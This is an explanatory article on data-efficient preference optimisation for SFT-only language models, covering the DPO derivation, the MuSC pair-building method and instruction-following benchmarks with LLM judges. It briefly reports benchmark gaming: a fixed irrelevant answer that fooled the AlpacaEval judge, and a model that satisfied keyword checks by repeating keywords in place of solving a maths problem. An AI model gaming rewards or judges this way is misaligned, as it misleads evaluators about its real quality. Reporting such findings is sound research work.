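# Data-efficient preference optimisation for language models trained only with supervised fine-tuning

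## From imitating answers to learning from comparisons

Preference optimisation trains a language model on comparisons between answers. Each comparison contains a better and a worse answer to the same request, and training makes the better one more likely relative to the worse. It usually follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. Developers often use tens of thousands of comparisons or more. Data-efficient preference optimisation aims for a useful improvement from far fewer, often a few thousand.

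Models with no training after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) are well suited to studying data-efficient preference optimisation, because earlier preference training cannot account for any of the gain. *MuSC* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) improved two such models with about 2,000 comparisons built from the models' own answers. Judging that result requires knowing what SFT leaves out and how the training rule uses a comparison.

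### What supervised fine-tuning teaches

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), given the text so far. Pretraining fits those probabilities to an enormous body of text, which leaves a model able to continue a document but unreliable at answering a request. SFT continues the training on a smaller set of prompts with good answers. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the answer, $y_t$ for its $t$-th token and $\pi_\theta$ for the model with adjustable parameters $\theta$. SFT then minimises

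$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = -\,\mathbb{E}\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

If the model gives the example's next token a probability of 0.2, that token adds 1.61 to the loss, compared with 0.69 at a probability of 0.5. Training lowers the total loss, so the model's output becomes more like the examples in format, phrasing and overall structure.

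Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to copy every answer in its dataset. Because probabilities must sum to one, making these answers more likely makes other answers less likely, whether they are good paraphrases or blunders. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of post-training, argues that imitation can teach a model whatever someone can demonstrate, but not what people can only judge.

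A prompt might ask for a product description of at most 100 words that ends with a question. An SFT example shows one description that does both, but doesn't distinguish the word limit from the subject, tone or choice of adjectives, so the model learns to copy them all equally. A preference pair consists of the prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response marked as worse. If the chosen response is the original description and the rejected one is similar in most respects but 140 words long, the main difference between them is length.

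*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as a change in the target of training, from a curated answer to a ranking of candidates. The change is also practical, because comparing two answers is often easier than writing a good one. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) adds that open-ended writing rarely has a single best answer to imitate, and gives length control as an example where contrasting responses worked well. However, a pair does not show why one answer was preferred, so if the chosen answer also happens to be more polite, training will reward politeness too.

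### What counts as an SFT-only model

An SFT-only model has been trained after pretraining only with SFT, without preferences or rewards. Whether a model qualifies depends on its training history, not its quality or name. Huang and colleagues used two such models, LLaMA-3-8B-UltraChat-200K and LLaMA-3-8B-Tulu-330K. Both were made by applying SFT to Meta's pretrained Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, using public datasets whose approximate sizes appear in the model names.

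Papers often call such a model "Base", which is confusing because the same word commonly means a model straight out of pretraining. In the "Base" setup of *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) run SFT on the UltraChat-200k dataset before preference optimisation, so they start from an SFT-only model. Their "Instruct" setup starts from chat models that companies had already released. They note in a footnote that it is unclear whether those models had received SFT alone or the full preference pipeline, but call them SFT models for simplicity. Huang and colleagues treat one of these models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, as already preference-trained, and ran their SFT-only experiment to exclude the influence of that training. Readers therefore have to check the training steps to know what a row labelled "SFT" or "Base" means.

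### From a reward to a loss on pairs

The older way to learn from comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, developers fit a reward model that predicts the comparisons, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to earn a high predicted reward. Most versions rely on the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, which dates from 1952. It supposes that each response has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

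$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it from the objective that RLHF already used, which is to maximise

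$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses that the new model produces, so it grows as the new model moves away from the reference model. The positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalised. The penalty is needed because a reward model is accurate only for responses like those it was trained on, and because a model trained to maximise reward alone can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

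The derivation takes four steps. First, define a distribution that reweights the reference model by the reward:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ is the sum over all responses that makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this into the objective turns it into $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is never below zero and equals zero only when the two distributions match. So $\pi^*$ is the best possible model.

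Second, solve the definition for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

On its own this is of little use, since nobody can sum over every possible response to find $Z(x)$. Third, put the expression into the Bradley–Terry formula. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, and the subtraction removes it. Fourth, replace the unknown $\pi^*$ with the model in training and choose the parameters that make the observed preferences most probable. With $y_w$ for the chosen response and $y_l$ for the rejected one, this gives the DPO loss:

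$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big).$$

Each term inside the brackets is a response's implicit reward, $\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, and the difference between the two is the reward margin. Training needs only a fixed file of pairs. DPO generates no new answers during fine-tuning, as *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, points out.

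The argument supposes a rater whose preferences follow Bradley–Terry. Huang and colleagues' pairs have no rater at all: the rejected response is what the model wrote after the researchers had removed some constraints from the request. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, worked out what DPO aims at when the assumption fails. If the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt come independently from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, the loss is lowest at

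$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

A response equally common among the chosen and the rejected keeps its old weight relative to other such responses. With $\beta=0.1$ the exponent is 10, so a response twice as common among the chosen would have its weight multiplied by 1,024 before rescaling. Real training changes the weights much less, but the formula gives the direction in which they change, even when the pairs are built by a recipe and don't reflect anyone's preference.

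### One pair in numbers

The gradient is the direction in which a small change of parameters alters the loss fastest; training steps the opposite way. For DPO it is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The bracketed term on the right raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(\cdot)$ in front of it scales the update, and is largest for pairs that the implicit reward still ranks incorrectly.

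At the start of training the model and its reference are identical, so both log-ratios are zero, the margin is zero and the loss is $\log 2\approx 0.69$. The gradient factor is 0.5. Suppose that after some steps the chosen response has a log-ratio of $+2$, which makes it about 7.4 times as probable as it was, and the rejected response has a log-ratio of $-3$, which leaves it at about a twentieth of its old probability. With $\beta=0.1$ the implicit rewards are $+0.2$ and $-0.3$. The margin is 0.5, the loss is $-\log\sigma(0.5)\approx 0.47$, and the gradient factor has dropped to $\sigma(-0.5)\approx 0.38$. Other gaps between the two log-ratios, at the same $\beta$, give these values:

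| Gap between log-ratios | Reward margin | Loss | Gradient factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −1.0 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 (start) | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 5 (the pair above) | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 5.0 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

The fading factor matters in practice. Rafailov and colleagues also tried unlikelihood training, which raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one without such weighting. On a summarisation task, the resulting model produced long strings of the word "when".

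The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. Log-ratios of $-1$ for the chosen response and $-6$ for the rejected one would give the same loss of 0.47, even though training would have made the chosen response less likely, a known side effect of DPO.

### What the reference model and beta do

Because the implicit reward measures change from the reference, a response with a higher reward can still be less probable. Suppose the reference model assigned the rejected response in the example $e^{10}$ (about 22,000) times the probability of the chosen one. After a gap of 5 has opened in favour of the chosen response, the rejected one is still about 150 times as probable, yet DPO counts the pair as correctly ranked. This happens often. In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) trained an SFT-only version of the Mistral 7B model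 with $\beta=0.1$ and tested it on held-out pairs. The implicit reward ranked the better response first in 71.8% of pairs, compared with 49.5% for plain probability.

A smaller $\beta$ lets the model move further. At $\beta=0.01$ the pair above would have a margin of 0.05 and a gradient factor of 0.49, so training would still push almost as hard as at the start. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation, and the *Index SLM Technical Report* still used 0.1 in 2026. Liu and colleagues found that lower values can do better, but that very low values do worse. They scored models on AlpacaEval 2, where a judging model compares answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo and the score corrects for length. Their Mistral model scored 7.6 before DPO, 14.0 at $\beta=0.1$, 16.3 at 0.01 and 12.4 at 0.005. A second SFT-only model, Tulu 2 7B, scored highest at 0.02, fell below its pre-DPO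 score at 0.01 and produced degenerate text at 0.005. These runs used about 64,000 pairs and up to three passes through them, so the best values may well differ for a run with 2,000.

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) describes a further problem with small datasets. If raters would prefer one response to another 80% of the time but the dataset contains only one comparison of the two, the winner's observed preference rate is 100%. The Bradley–Terry model can match a 100% preference only with an infinite difference in reward. The DPO loss for that pair therefore keeps falling as the gap widens, whatever the value of $\beta$, and the penalty that $\beta$ represents sets no firm limit on the gap. In the paper's small simulations with three possible actions, DPO ended up putting all its probability on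 the winning action at every penalty strength tested. Language models seldom get that far because training stops after a few passes over the data, but the number of steps and the learning rate then partly control how far the model moves from its starting point, which in theory is the role of $\beta$.

Their remedy, IPO, replaces the logistic loss with a squared one that pulls the gap between the two log-ratios towards a fixed target, $1/(2\tau)$, where $\tau$ corresponds to DPO's $\beta$. With $\tau=0.1$ the target is 5, so IPO would leave the gap in the worked pair unchanged, while DPO would keep widening it. Meng and colleagues' method, SimPO, drops the reference model, scores each response by its average log-probability per token, and requires the chosen response to beat the rejected one by a set margin. Their SFT-only Llama 3 model scored 6.2 on AlpacaEval 2 before preference training,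 and 14.4 after IPO, 18.2 after DPO and 22.0 after SimPO, so IPO did worse than DPO in that test despite DPO's theoretical weakness.

### Every token counts the same

A model produces a response one token at a time, and the probability of the whole is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so a response's log-ratio is

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\sum_{t}\big(\log p_t-\log q_t\big),$$

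where $p_t$ and $q_t$ are the probabilities that the model in training and the reference model give to the $t$-th token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Every token has a coefficient of one, so the loss is the same whether the chosen response's $+2$ comes from 200 tokens that each became 1% more probable or from a single token whose probability rose from 0.10 to 0.74.

Tokens with the same coefficient can change in probability by different amounts. A token to which the model already gives a probability of 0.99 has almost no room to rise, so its gradient is small. Liu and colleagues found that DPO changed the probabilities of a small portion of tokens far more than the rest. But the loss does not direct the change to the tokens that made one response better. If a rejected response breaks one constraint out of five, the words that satisfied the other four receive the same downward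 coefficient as the words that broke the fifth.

Huang and colleagues consider this a particular problem for requests with many constraints, where answers are long and partly right. Building on a token-level derivation of DPO, they multiply each token's term in the sum by a weight, so that some tokens count more than others.

### Four meanings of "data-efficient"

A method can be economical with training pairs, with labels, with prompts or with computation, and saving on one may mean spending on another.

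Huang and colleagues used 2,000 comparison pairs, while the *Index SLM Technical Report* describes more than 100,000. They put their figure at roughly 1% of the SFT data, which is right for the UltraChat model, but for the Tulu model, which had 330,000 SFT examples, it is closer to 0.6%. Both models had already been through SFT, so the percentage covers only the added stage and leaves out most of the data used to train the finished model. Each pair also contains two responses, while an SFT example contains one.

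Labels are the judgements of which response is better. Huang and colleagues needed none from people or from a stronger model, whereas the Index developers had people construct and annotate their pairs for instruction constraints. Huang and colleagues still used outside instructions for the SFT-only models. They drew all 2,000 from the WizardLM dataset, which they say grew out of a method that uses GPT-4 to make instructions more complex. They also tested a version in which the models wrote their own instructions from ten examples, but report it only for the preference-trained models.

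One prompt can yield several pairs, so the two are easy to confuse. In an experiment on film reviews, Rafailov and colleagues sampled four completions for each of 25,000 prompts and compared every completion with every other, which gave six pairs per prompt and 150,000 in all. At the same rate, 2,000 pairs would need only about 330 prompts and would cover a much narrower range than 2,000 separate instructions.

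When Meng and colleagues call SimPO more efficient than DPO, they mean that it uses less computation. Because it runs no reference model, it cut training time by about 20% and peak memory by about 10% compared with a standard DPO implementation on the same number of pairs. Making the pairs also takes work. In their "Instruct" setup, they sampled five responses to every prompt and had another model score them all. Huang and colleagues avoid the scoring, but before training they have to split each instruction into its constraints, write two new versions of the instruction and generate a response to each version.

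## How complex and general instruction following are scored

Huang and colleagues tested their models on four benchmarks. CFBench, FollowBench and ComplexBench measure complex instruction following, which means meeting several explicit constraints in one request, such as length, format and content. AlpacaEval 2 measures general instruction following, which means answering ordinary open-ended requests well. All four depend on an LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares responses in place of a person, so the judge's errors and biases affect the scores.

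### Rates per constraint and per instruction

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *CFBench*, assembled 1,000 Chinese instructions based on real requests, with 4.24 constraints each on average. Every instruction has a checklist, and GPT-4o marks each item on it as met or unmet. Suppose there are $m$ instructions and the $i$-th has $n_i$ constraints. Let $s_i^j$ be 1 if the response to instruction $i$ meets constraint $j$, and 0 otherwise. The constraint satisfaction rate (CSR) and instruction satisfaction rate (ISR) are then

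$$\text{CSR}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{j=1}^{n_i}s_i^j,\qquad \text{ISR}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\prod_{j=1}^{n_i}s_i^j.$$

CSR is the average share of constraints that a response meets. ISR is the share of instructions for which the response meets every constraint.

Suppose a model answers three instructions with five constraints each, and meets 5, 4 and 4 of them. Its CSR is 13/15, or 0.87, but its ISR is only 1/3. A model that meets 5, 5 and 2 has a lower CSR (12/15, or 0.80) but a higher ISR (2/3). Which model is better depends on how useful an almost correct answer is.

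The priority satisfaction rate (PSR) is a compromise between the two. Annotators mark some constraints as primary, and a response that misses any of these fails. A response that meets them all scores $0.5+0.5A$, where $A$ is its average score on the secondary constraints, and passes if the result is above 0.8. Zhang and colleagues based that threshold on user feedback. Suppose each instruction in the example has two primary and three secondary constraints, and that of the two responses that meet four constraints, one misses a secondary constraint and the other misses a primary one. The first scores 0.83 and passes, the second fails, and the PSR is 2/3.

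ISR also exaggerates small changes in reliability. A model that met each of five constraints independently 90% of the time would meet all five 59% of the time. At 95% per constraint, it would meet all five 77% of the time, so a 5-point improvement on each constraint would raise ISR by 18 points.

### Adding and combining constraints

*FollowBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) starts with a simple request and adds one constraint at a time, up to five. For example, a request for five films becomes one for five Chinese films, then for five Chinese films from before 1990. At each level, the hard satisfaction rate (HSR) is the share of responses that meet every added constraint, and the soft satisfaction rate (SSR) is the share of added constraints met across all responses.

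FollowBench's hard and soft rates match CFBench's ISR and CSR, except that FollowBench reports them for each level as well as on average. Between levels one and five, the hard rate of a November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 84.7% to 61.9%, and its soft rate fell from 84.7% to 72.3%. If the failures at level five had been independent, a soft rate of 72.3% would have meant a hard rate of about 20%. The failures were therefore concentrated in a minority of responses.

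Many professional requests have more structure than a list of constraints. Wen, Ke and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition*, built ComplexBench around the ways in which constraints combine:

- **And:** the response must meet several constraints at once, such as a summary in bullet points and under 100 words.
- **Chain:** the response must complete several tasks in order, each with its own constraints.
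- **Selection:** a condition determines which constraints apply, such as "describe the painting in English if it contains an animal, and otherwise in Chinese".

Tasks and branches can contain further chains and selections. The benchmark's 1,150 instructions come with 5,306 yes-or-no questions, and some answers depend on others. If $r_q$ is 1 when the answer to question $q$ is yes, and $\text{Dep}(q)$ is the set of questions on which $q$ depends, the adjusted result is

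$$r'_q=r_q\wedge\bigwedge_{p\in \text{Dep}(q)}r_p.$$

In the painting example, an English description of the *Mona Lisa* would follow the wrong branch, so every question about the correct branch would count as failed, however good the description. The final score is the share of all questions that pass after this adjustment. Instructions with more questions therefore have more weight, whereas CFBench weights every instruction equally.

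The same GPT-4 version scored 0.881 on instructions with only "And" combinations, and 0.675 on those with both chains and selections. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the preference-trained model from the previous section, fell from 0.778 to 0.484. Wen and colleagues also varied the conditions in selection instructions and counted each group of variants as correct only if the model handled all of them. With nested selections, GPT-4 succeeded on 14.9% of groups.

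### Constraints that code can check

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced IFEval, which uses only constraints that a short program can verify, such as a minimum number of words or a required keyword. It has 541 prompts with one to three constraints each, according to the benchmark paper *LIFT* (2026). IFEval's "prompt-level" accuracy, like CFBench's instruction rate, is the share of prompts with every constraint met. Its "instruction-level" accuracy is instead the share of individual constraints met. Both have a strict version and a loose one, which allows slips such as an extra opening line.

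Code gives a response the same score every time, and *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) lists scale and reproducibility as the main advantages of code over LLM judges. But counting the words in a recipe doesn't show whether the recipe would work, and a fixed list of constraint types is easy to train for.

IFEval draws on only 25 constraint templates. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, found that many leading models, some with as few as 2 billion parameters, scored above 80% on it. They then built IFBench from 300 previously unreleased prompts and 58 new constraint types, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet all scored below 50%, which the researchers attribute to overfitting on IFEval's templates. Some of the gap may reflect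 harder constraints, since the researchers chose the new ones to be challenging.

IFEval still separates smaller open models. *DIAL* (2026), a study of how to steer models towards instructions, reports that five open models met every constraint in 61.7% to 83.4% of IFEval prompts under the strict rule. On CFBench, DeepSeek-R1 is the best model that Zhang and colleagues list, with a CSR of 0.908, an ISR of 0.699 and a PSR of 0.783. Its ISR was 0.524 on the harder half of the test. DeepSeek-R1 dates from January 2025, and the models below 50% on IFBench from the first half of that year, so none of these scores is the limit for the strongest models in late 2026.

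Newer benchmarks use longer checklists. *LIFT* describes two of them, AdvancedIF and ComplexConstraints. AdvancedIF has 1,645 prompts with an average of 6 to 10 criteria each, and ComplexConstraints has 75 public prompts with 10 to 40 criteria each. Experts wrote the criteria for both.

### Win rates on everyday requests

AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions. For each one, a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better than GPT-4 Turbo's. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so a model equal to GPT-4 Turbo scores 50%.

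Longer answers tend to win. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, therefore estimate what the win rate would have been if both answers had the same length. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

$$P(\text{win})=\sigma\left(\theta+\phi\tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta\ell}{\text{sd}(\Delta\ell)}\right)+\psi\gamma_x\right).$$

$\theta$ is the tested model's general advantage over GPT-4 Turbo, which is usually negative. $\Delta\ell$ is the difference in length between the two answers, and $\phi$ is the effect of that difference on the judge. The tanh function makes each further increase in length count for less. The last term accounts for the instruction's difficulty $\gamma_x$, and $\psi$ is the effect of that difficulty on the comparison. The length-controlled win rate sets the middle term to zero and averages the resulting probabilities over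 all instructions.

If $\theta+\psi\gamma_x$ is $-1.5$ for an instruction and extra length contributes $+0.5$, the predicted chance of winning is 27%, compared with 18% without the length term.

The correction matters for SFT-only models because their answers are short. Before preference training, Huang and colleagues' two models averaged 861 and 992 characters per answer, compared with 2,049 for GPT-4 Turbo in Dubois and colleagues' data. The two models' corrected scores are therefore estimates of how they would score if their answers were more than twice as long.

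Two other tests appear often in this literature. MT-Bench has 80 questions, and a judge scores each answer from 1 to 10. Arena-Hard-Auto compares a model's answers to 500 difficult prompts with those of an older GPT-4. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) reports that Arena-Hard-Auto's rankings have 98.6% agreement with those on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models, and that testing a model costs about $20.

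### How often judges agree with people

GPT-4's verdicts on MT-Bench matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other, according to the review of evidence on judges in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026). When the task is to check constraints, agreement depends heavily on what the judge is given. Jiang and colleagues had three experts check whether responses met all the constraints in 100 cases. Their judge, which was given each stage at which a constraint was added, agreed with the experts' majority verdict in 88% of cases. Agreement fell to 79% without those stages, and to 67% with a standard prompt for rating overall quality, where any score above 5 counted as a pass. The experts agreed with one another 85% of the time, so some of the remaining disagreement probably comes from ambiguous cases.

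Wen and colleagues found that LLM judges are weak at counting. On questions that code could answer, their judge agreed with people 82.0% of the time when it worked alone, and 95.4% when it picked out the relevant text and code did the check. These questions were only 17% of the total, so overall agreement rose from 85.6% to 87.8%. Picking the better of two responses was harder. The full method agreed with people on which response won, or that the two tied, in 61.4% of pairs, compared with 51.2% for a single score out of ten.

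For CFBench, Zhang and colleagues compared the judge's PSR verdicts with those of three experts on answers from one 7-billion-parameter model and reported a kappa of 0.77 (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect). *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) reports agreement of 0.82 between experts and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on single constraints. Much of this reliability seems to come from explicit criteria. *RAVEL* (2026), a study of writing tasks, tested how well its judge identified which of two responses people had rated higher. The judge scored 88 to 92 across four kinds of task, but only 72 to 78 without its list of criteria.

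Good overall agreement still leaves many individual errors. *RubricEval* (2026) describes the reliability of judgements on single criteria as largely unexplored, and *MCJudgeBench* (2026) aims to test judges constraint by constraint. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found substantial noise even in advanced models, though its tasks were research and coding, not short written answers. Checking several criteria in one call, as FollowBench does with all the criteria for a response, saved computation but lowered accuracy somewhat. Taking a majority vote over repeated judgements helped, but each extra vote helped less.

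Random errors by the judge tend to hide real gains in the instruction rate. As a rough example, if the judge were wrong about 12% of constraints, independently of one another, a response that meets all five constraints would get full marks only 53% of the time, and one that meets four would get full marks 7% of the time. If training made a tenth of a model's answers meet five constraints instead of four, the true instruction rate would rise by 10 points but the measured rate by less than 5. A judge that systematically prefers some feature of the answers can also create false gains.

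### Length, style and manipulation

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) documented position bias and verbosity bias in LLM judges. To test for position bias, the researchers generated pairs of similar answers with the same model and checked whether a judge's choice depended on the order. Most judges favoured the answer shown first. To test for verbosity bias, they lengthened 23 answers containing numbered lists by repeating content. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* puts position bias at 5–15%, verbosity bias at 10–20% and a preference for answers from the judge's own model family at 10–25%. These rough ranges come from a secondary source and vary with the judge and the task.

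AlpacaEval presents the two answers in random order, so position favours neither model on average. Its length correction only partly removes the effect of answer length. Dubois and colleagues tested this by asking models to be either concise or as detailed as possible. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% before correction and from 41.9% to 51.6% after it. Claude 2.1's corrected rate still ranged from 18.2% to 30.3%. Some of that difference may be justified, because a detailed answer can be more useful. The corrected rate for Alpaca 7B, whose scores are closest to those of Huang and colleagues' SFT-only models, ranged only from 4.5% to 6.8%.

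Dubois and colleagues defend the correction by noting that it raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. Chatbot Arena's voters may also like long answers, so the higher correlation is better evidence of agreement with human preferences than of accuracy. The correction also created a new weakness. When GPT-4's answers were cut to a few characters, except where they were already strong, it scored 3.7% without the correction and 25.9% with it. A penalty on the size of the length term reduced the corrected score to 12.2%.

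The correction does not address tone or formatting. *MCJudgeBench* cites earlier work in which style led judges to choose answers that followed the instruction less well. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that verbosity bias differs between model families, so a remedy developed for one judge may not work for another. Deliberate manipulation can distort scores far more. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reports a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% for one fixed, irrelevant answer designed to confuse the judge.

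### Small tests and changing judges

With 805 instructions, a plain win rate near 11% has a 95% margin of error of at most about 2.2 points. A rise from 6% to 11% is therefore unlikely to come from the choice of instructions alone, but a gap of one point between two methods could. For Arena-Hard-Auto, Zheng and colleagues report an interval of about 2 points on either side of a leading model's score.

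CFBench's 1,000 instructions allow similar precision. Suppose preference training makes a model pass 130 instructions that it used to fail, and fail 60 that it used to pass. Its instruction rate rises by 7 points, with a margin of about 2.7 points. FollowBench is less precise at any single level because its 820 instructions are spread over five levels. With 164 instructions per level, a rate around 50% has a margin of nearly 8 points. Zhang and colleagues criticise FollowBench for having only 85 instructions that mix different kinds of constraint, or 17 per level, although such mixtures are common in real requests.

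These margins cover only the choice of test items, but results also vary with the judge and the training run. When Dubois and colleagues scored the same five models with three judges, Mistral Large's win rate ranged from 28.2% to 45.5%, although the models' ranking did not change. For FollowBench, Jiang and colleagues used a November 2023 version of GPT-4, Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o, and *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini, so scores from the three papers are not directly comparable. Huang and colleagues also replaced AlpacaEval 2's usual judge with GPT-4o, so their win rates shouldn't be compared with those on its public leaderboard.

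Scores can differ even with similar judges. Llama-3-8B-Instruct has a CFBench instruction rate of 0.21 in Zhang and colleagues' results and 0.24 in Huang and colleagues'. Huang and colleagues also appear to list one trained model in two places, with the same win rate and answer length but instruction rates of 0.30 and 0.34. The model may have been judged twice, or the numbers may have been mixed up between tables. A difference of 0.03 or 0.04 on CFBench therefore needs support from another test. Huang and colleagues' main results also give one score per method, with no measure of how much it would change with a second training run.

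### From one kind of test to the other

Models that do well on one instruction-following test usually do well on others. Across nine models, Wen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between ComplexBench and IFEval scores. The correlation between ComplexBench and MATH, a mathematics test, was higher, at 0.90. Much of the agreement probably comes from differences in general capability, so it is weak evidence that training for one skill improves another. Two models can also rank differently on different tests. In Jiang and colleagues' comparison, WizardLM-13B beat GPT-3.5 on the original AlpacaEval, by 89.2 to 86.3, but fully satisfied only 2.2 consecutive levels of FollowBench on average, compared with 2.9 for GPT-3.5.

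Training experiments are more informative. Pyatkin and colleagues report scores for several versions of Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They trained some of them by reinforcement learning, with a reward whenever code confirmed that a response met a constraint:

| Version of Tülu 3 | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 72.8 | 20.7 | 12.4 |
| After DPO | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
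| DPO, then constraint rewards | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| DPO, then constraint and preference rewards | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

DPO raised all three scores. Constraint rewards then produced large gains on the code-checked tests but lowered the AlpacaEval 2 win rate by 12 points. The judge also rated the resulting answers lower when scoring only the main task. In an extreme case, the model answered a mathematics problem by repeating the required keywords. Adding a reward for general quality recovered most of the lost win rate but removed much of the gain on IFBench.

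Stronger models can show the same conflict. *Learning to Follow In-Context Watermark Instructions via Self-Distillation* (2026) tested 14 models on instructions to hide a detectable pattern in their text. On one kind of pattern, Gemini 3 Pro complied almost perfectly but scored lowest of all the models on judged quality. On another, every model wrote well but none followed the instruction reliably.

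A model can give better answers without following instructions more closely. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) found that training on smaller, better SFT datasets improved scores for knowledge and answer quality, but IFEval scores were higher with the full dataset.

A higher constraint rate is evidence that a model meets more constraints of the kinds tested, and a higher win rate is evidence that a judge prefers its answers. ComplexBench covers some of both, because its questions include whether the response completes the basic task. When constraint rates and win rates rise together, as they did for Huang and colleagues' SFT-only models, the model has probably not gained compliance by sacrificing quality. But GPT-4o judged all four of their benchmarks, so a change in style that it favours could have raised every score. IFEval or IFBench would be a useful check, since they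 score responses with code, and style doesn't affect the result unless a constraint mentions it.

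## Making preference pairs by removing constraints from instructions

In MuSC, Huang and colleagues have the same model answer a full instruction and a version with some constraints removed. They use the answer to the full instruction as the chosen response and the other answer as the rejected response.

### From one instruction to one pair

Suppose a building manager asks: "Write a notice telling residents that the water will be off on Tuesday morning. Keep it under 80 words, use the 24-hour clock, list the preparations as bullet points, apologise, avoid exclamation marks, and sign it from the caretaker." Turning this instruction into a preference pair takes four steps.

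1. The model splits the instruction into seven constraints: the task itself (a notice about the water), the word limit, the 24-hour clock, the bullet points, the apology, the ban on exclamation marks and the signature. The prompt for this step includes worked examples.
2. Huang and colleagues remove 30% of the constraints at random, which here means two. Suppose the word limit and the ban on exclamation marks go. They never remove the first constraint, because it usually states the task.
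3. The model turns each list back into an instruction, one with all seven constraints and one with the remaining five.
4. The model answers both instructions.

The answer to the full instruction might be a plain notice of 74 words, while the answer to the instruction with constraints removed might have 118 words and end with "Thank you for your patience!" DPO then treats both as answers to the full instruction, so the longer notice counts as the worse one.

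The full instruction also goes through the third step, although the original wording was available. If the split loses a detail, both versions of the instruction lose it, so the error doesn't create a false difference between the two answers.

Huang and colleagues keep only instructions with three to ten constraints, so the 30% rule removes about one to three constraints from each. They also discard pairs with identical answers.

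### What makes a useful rejected response

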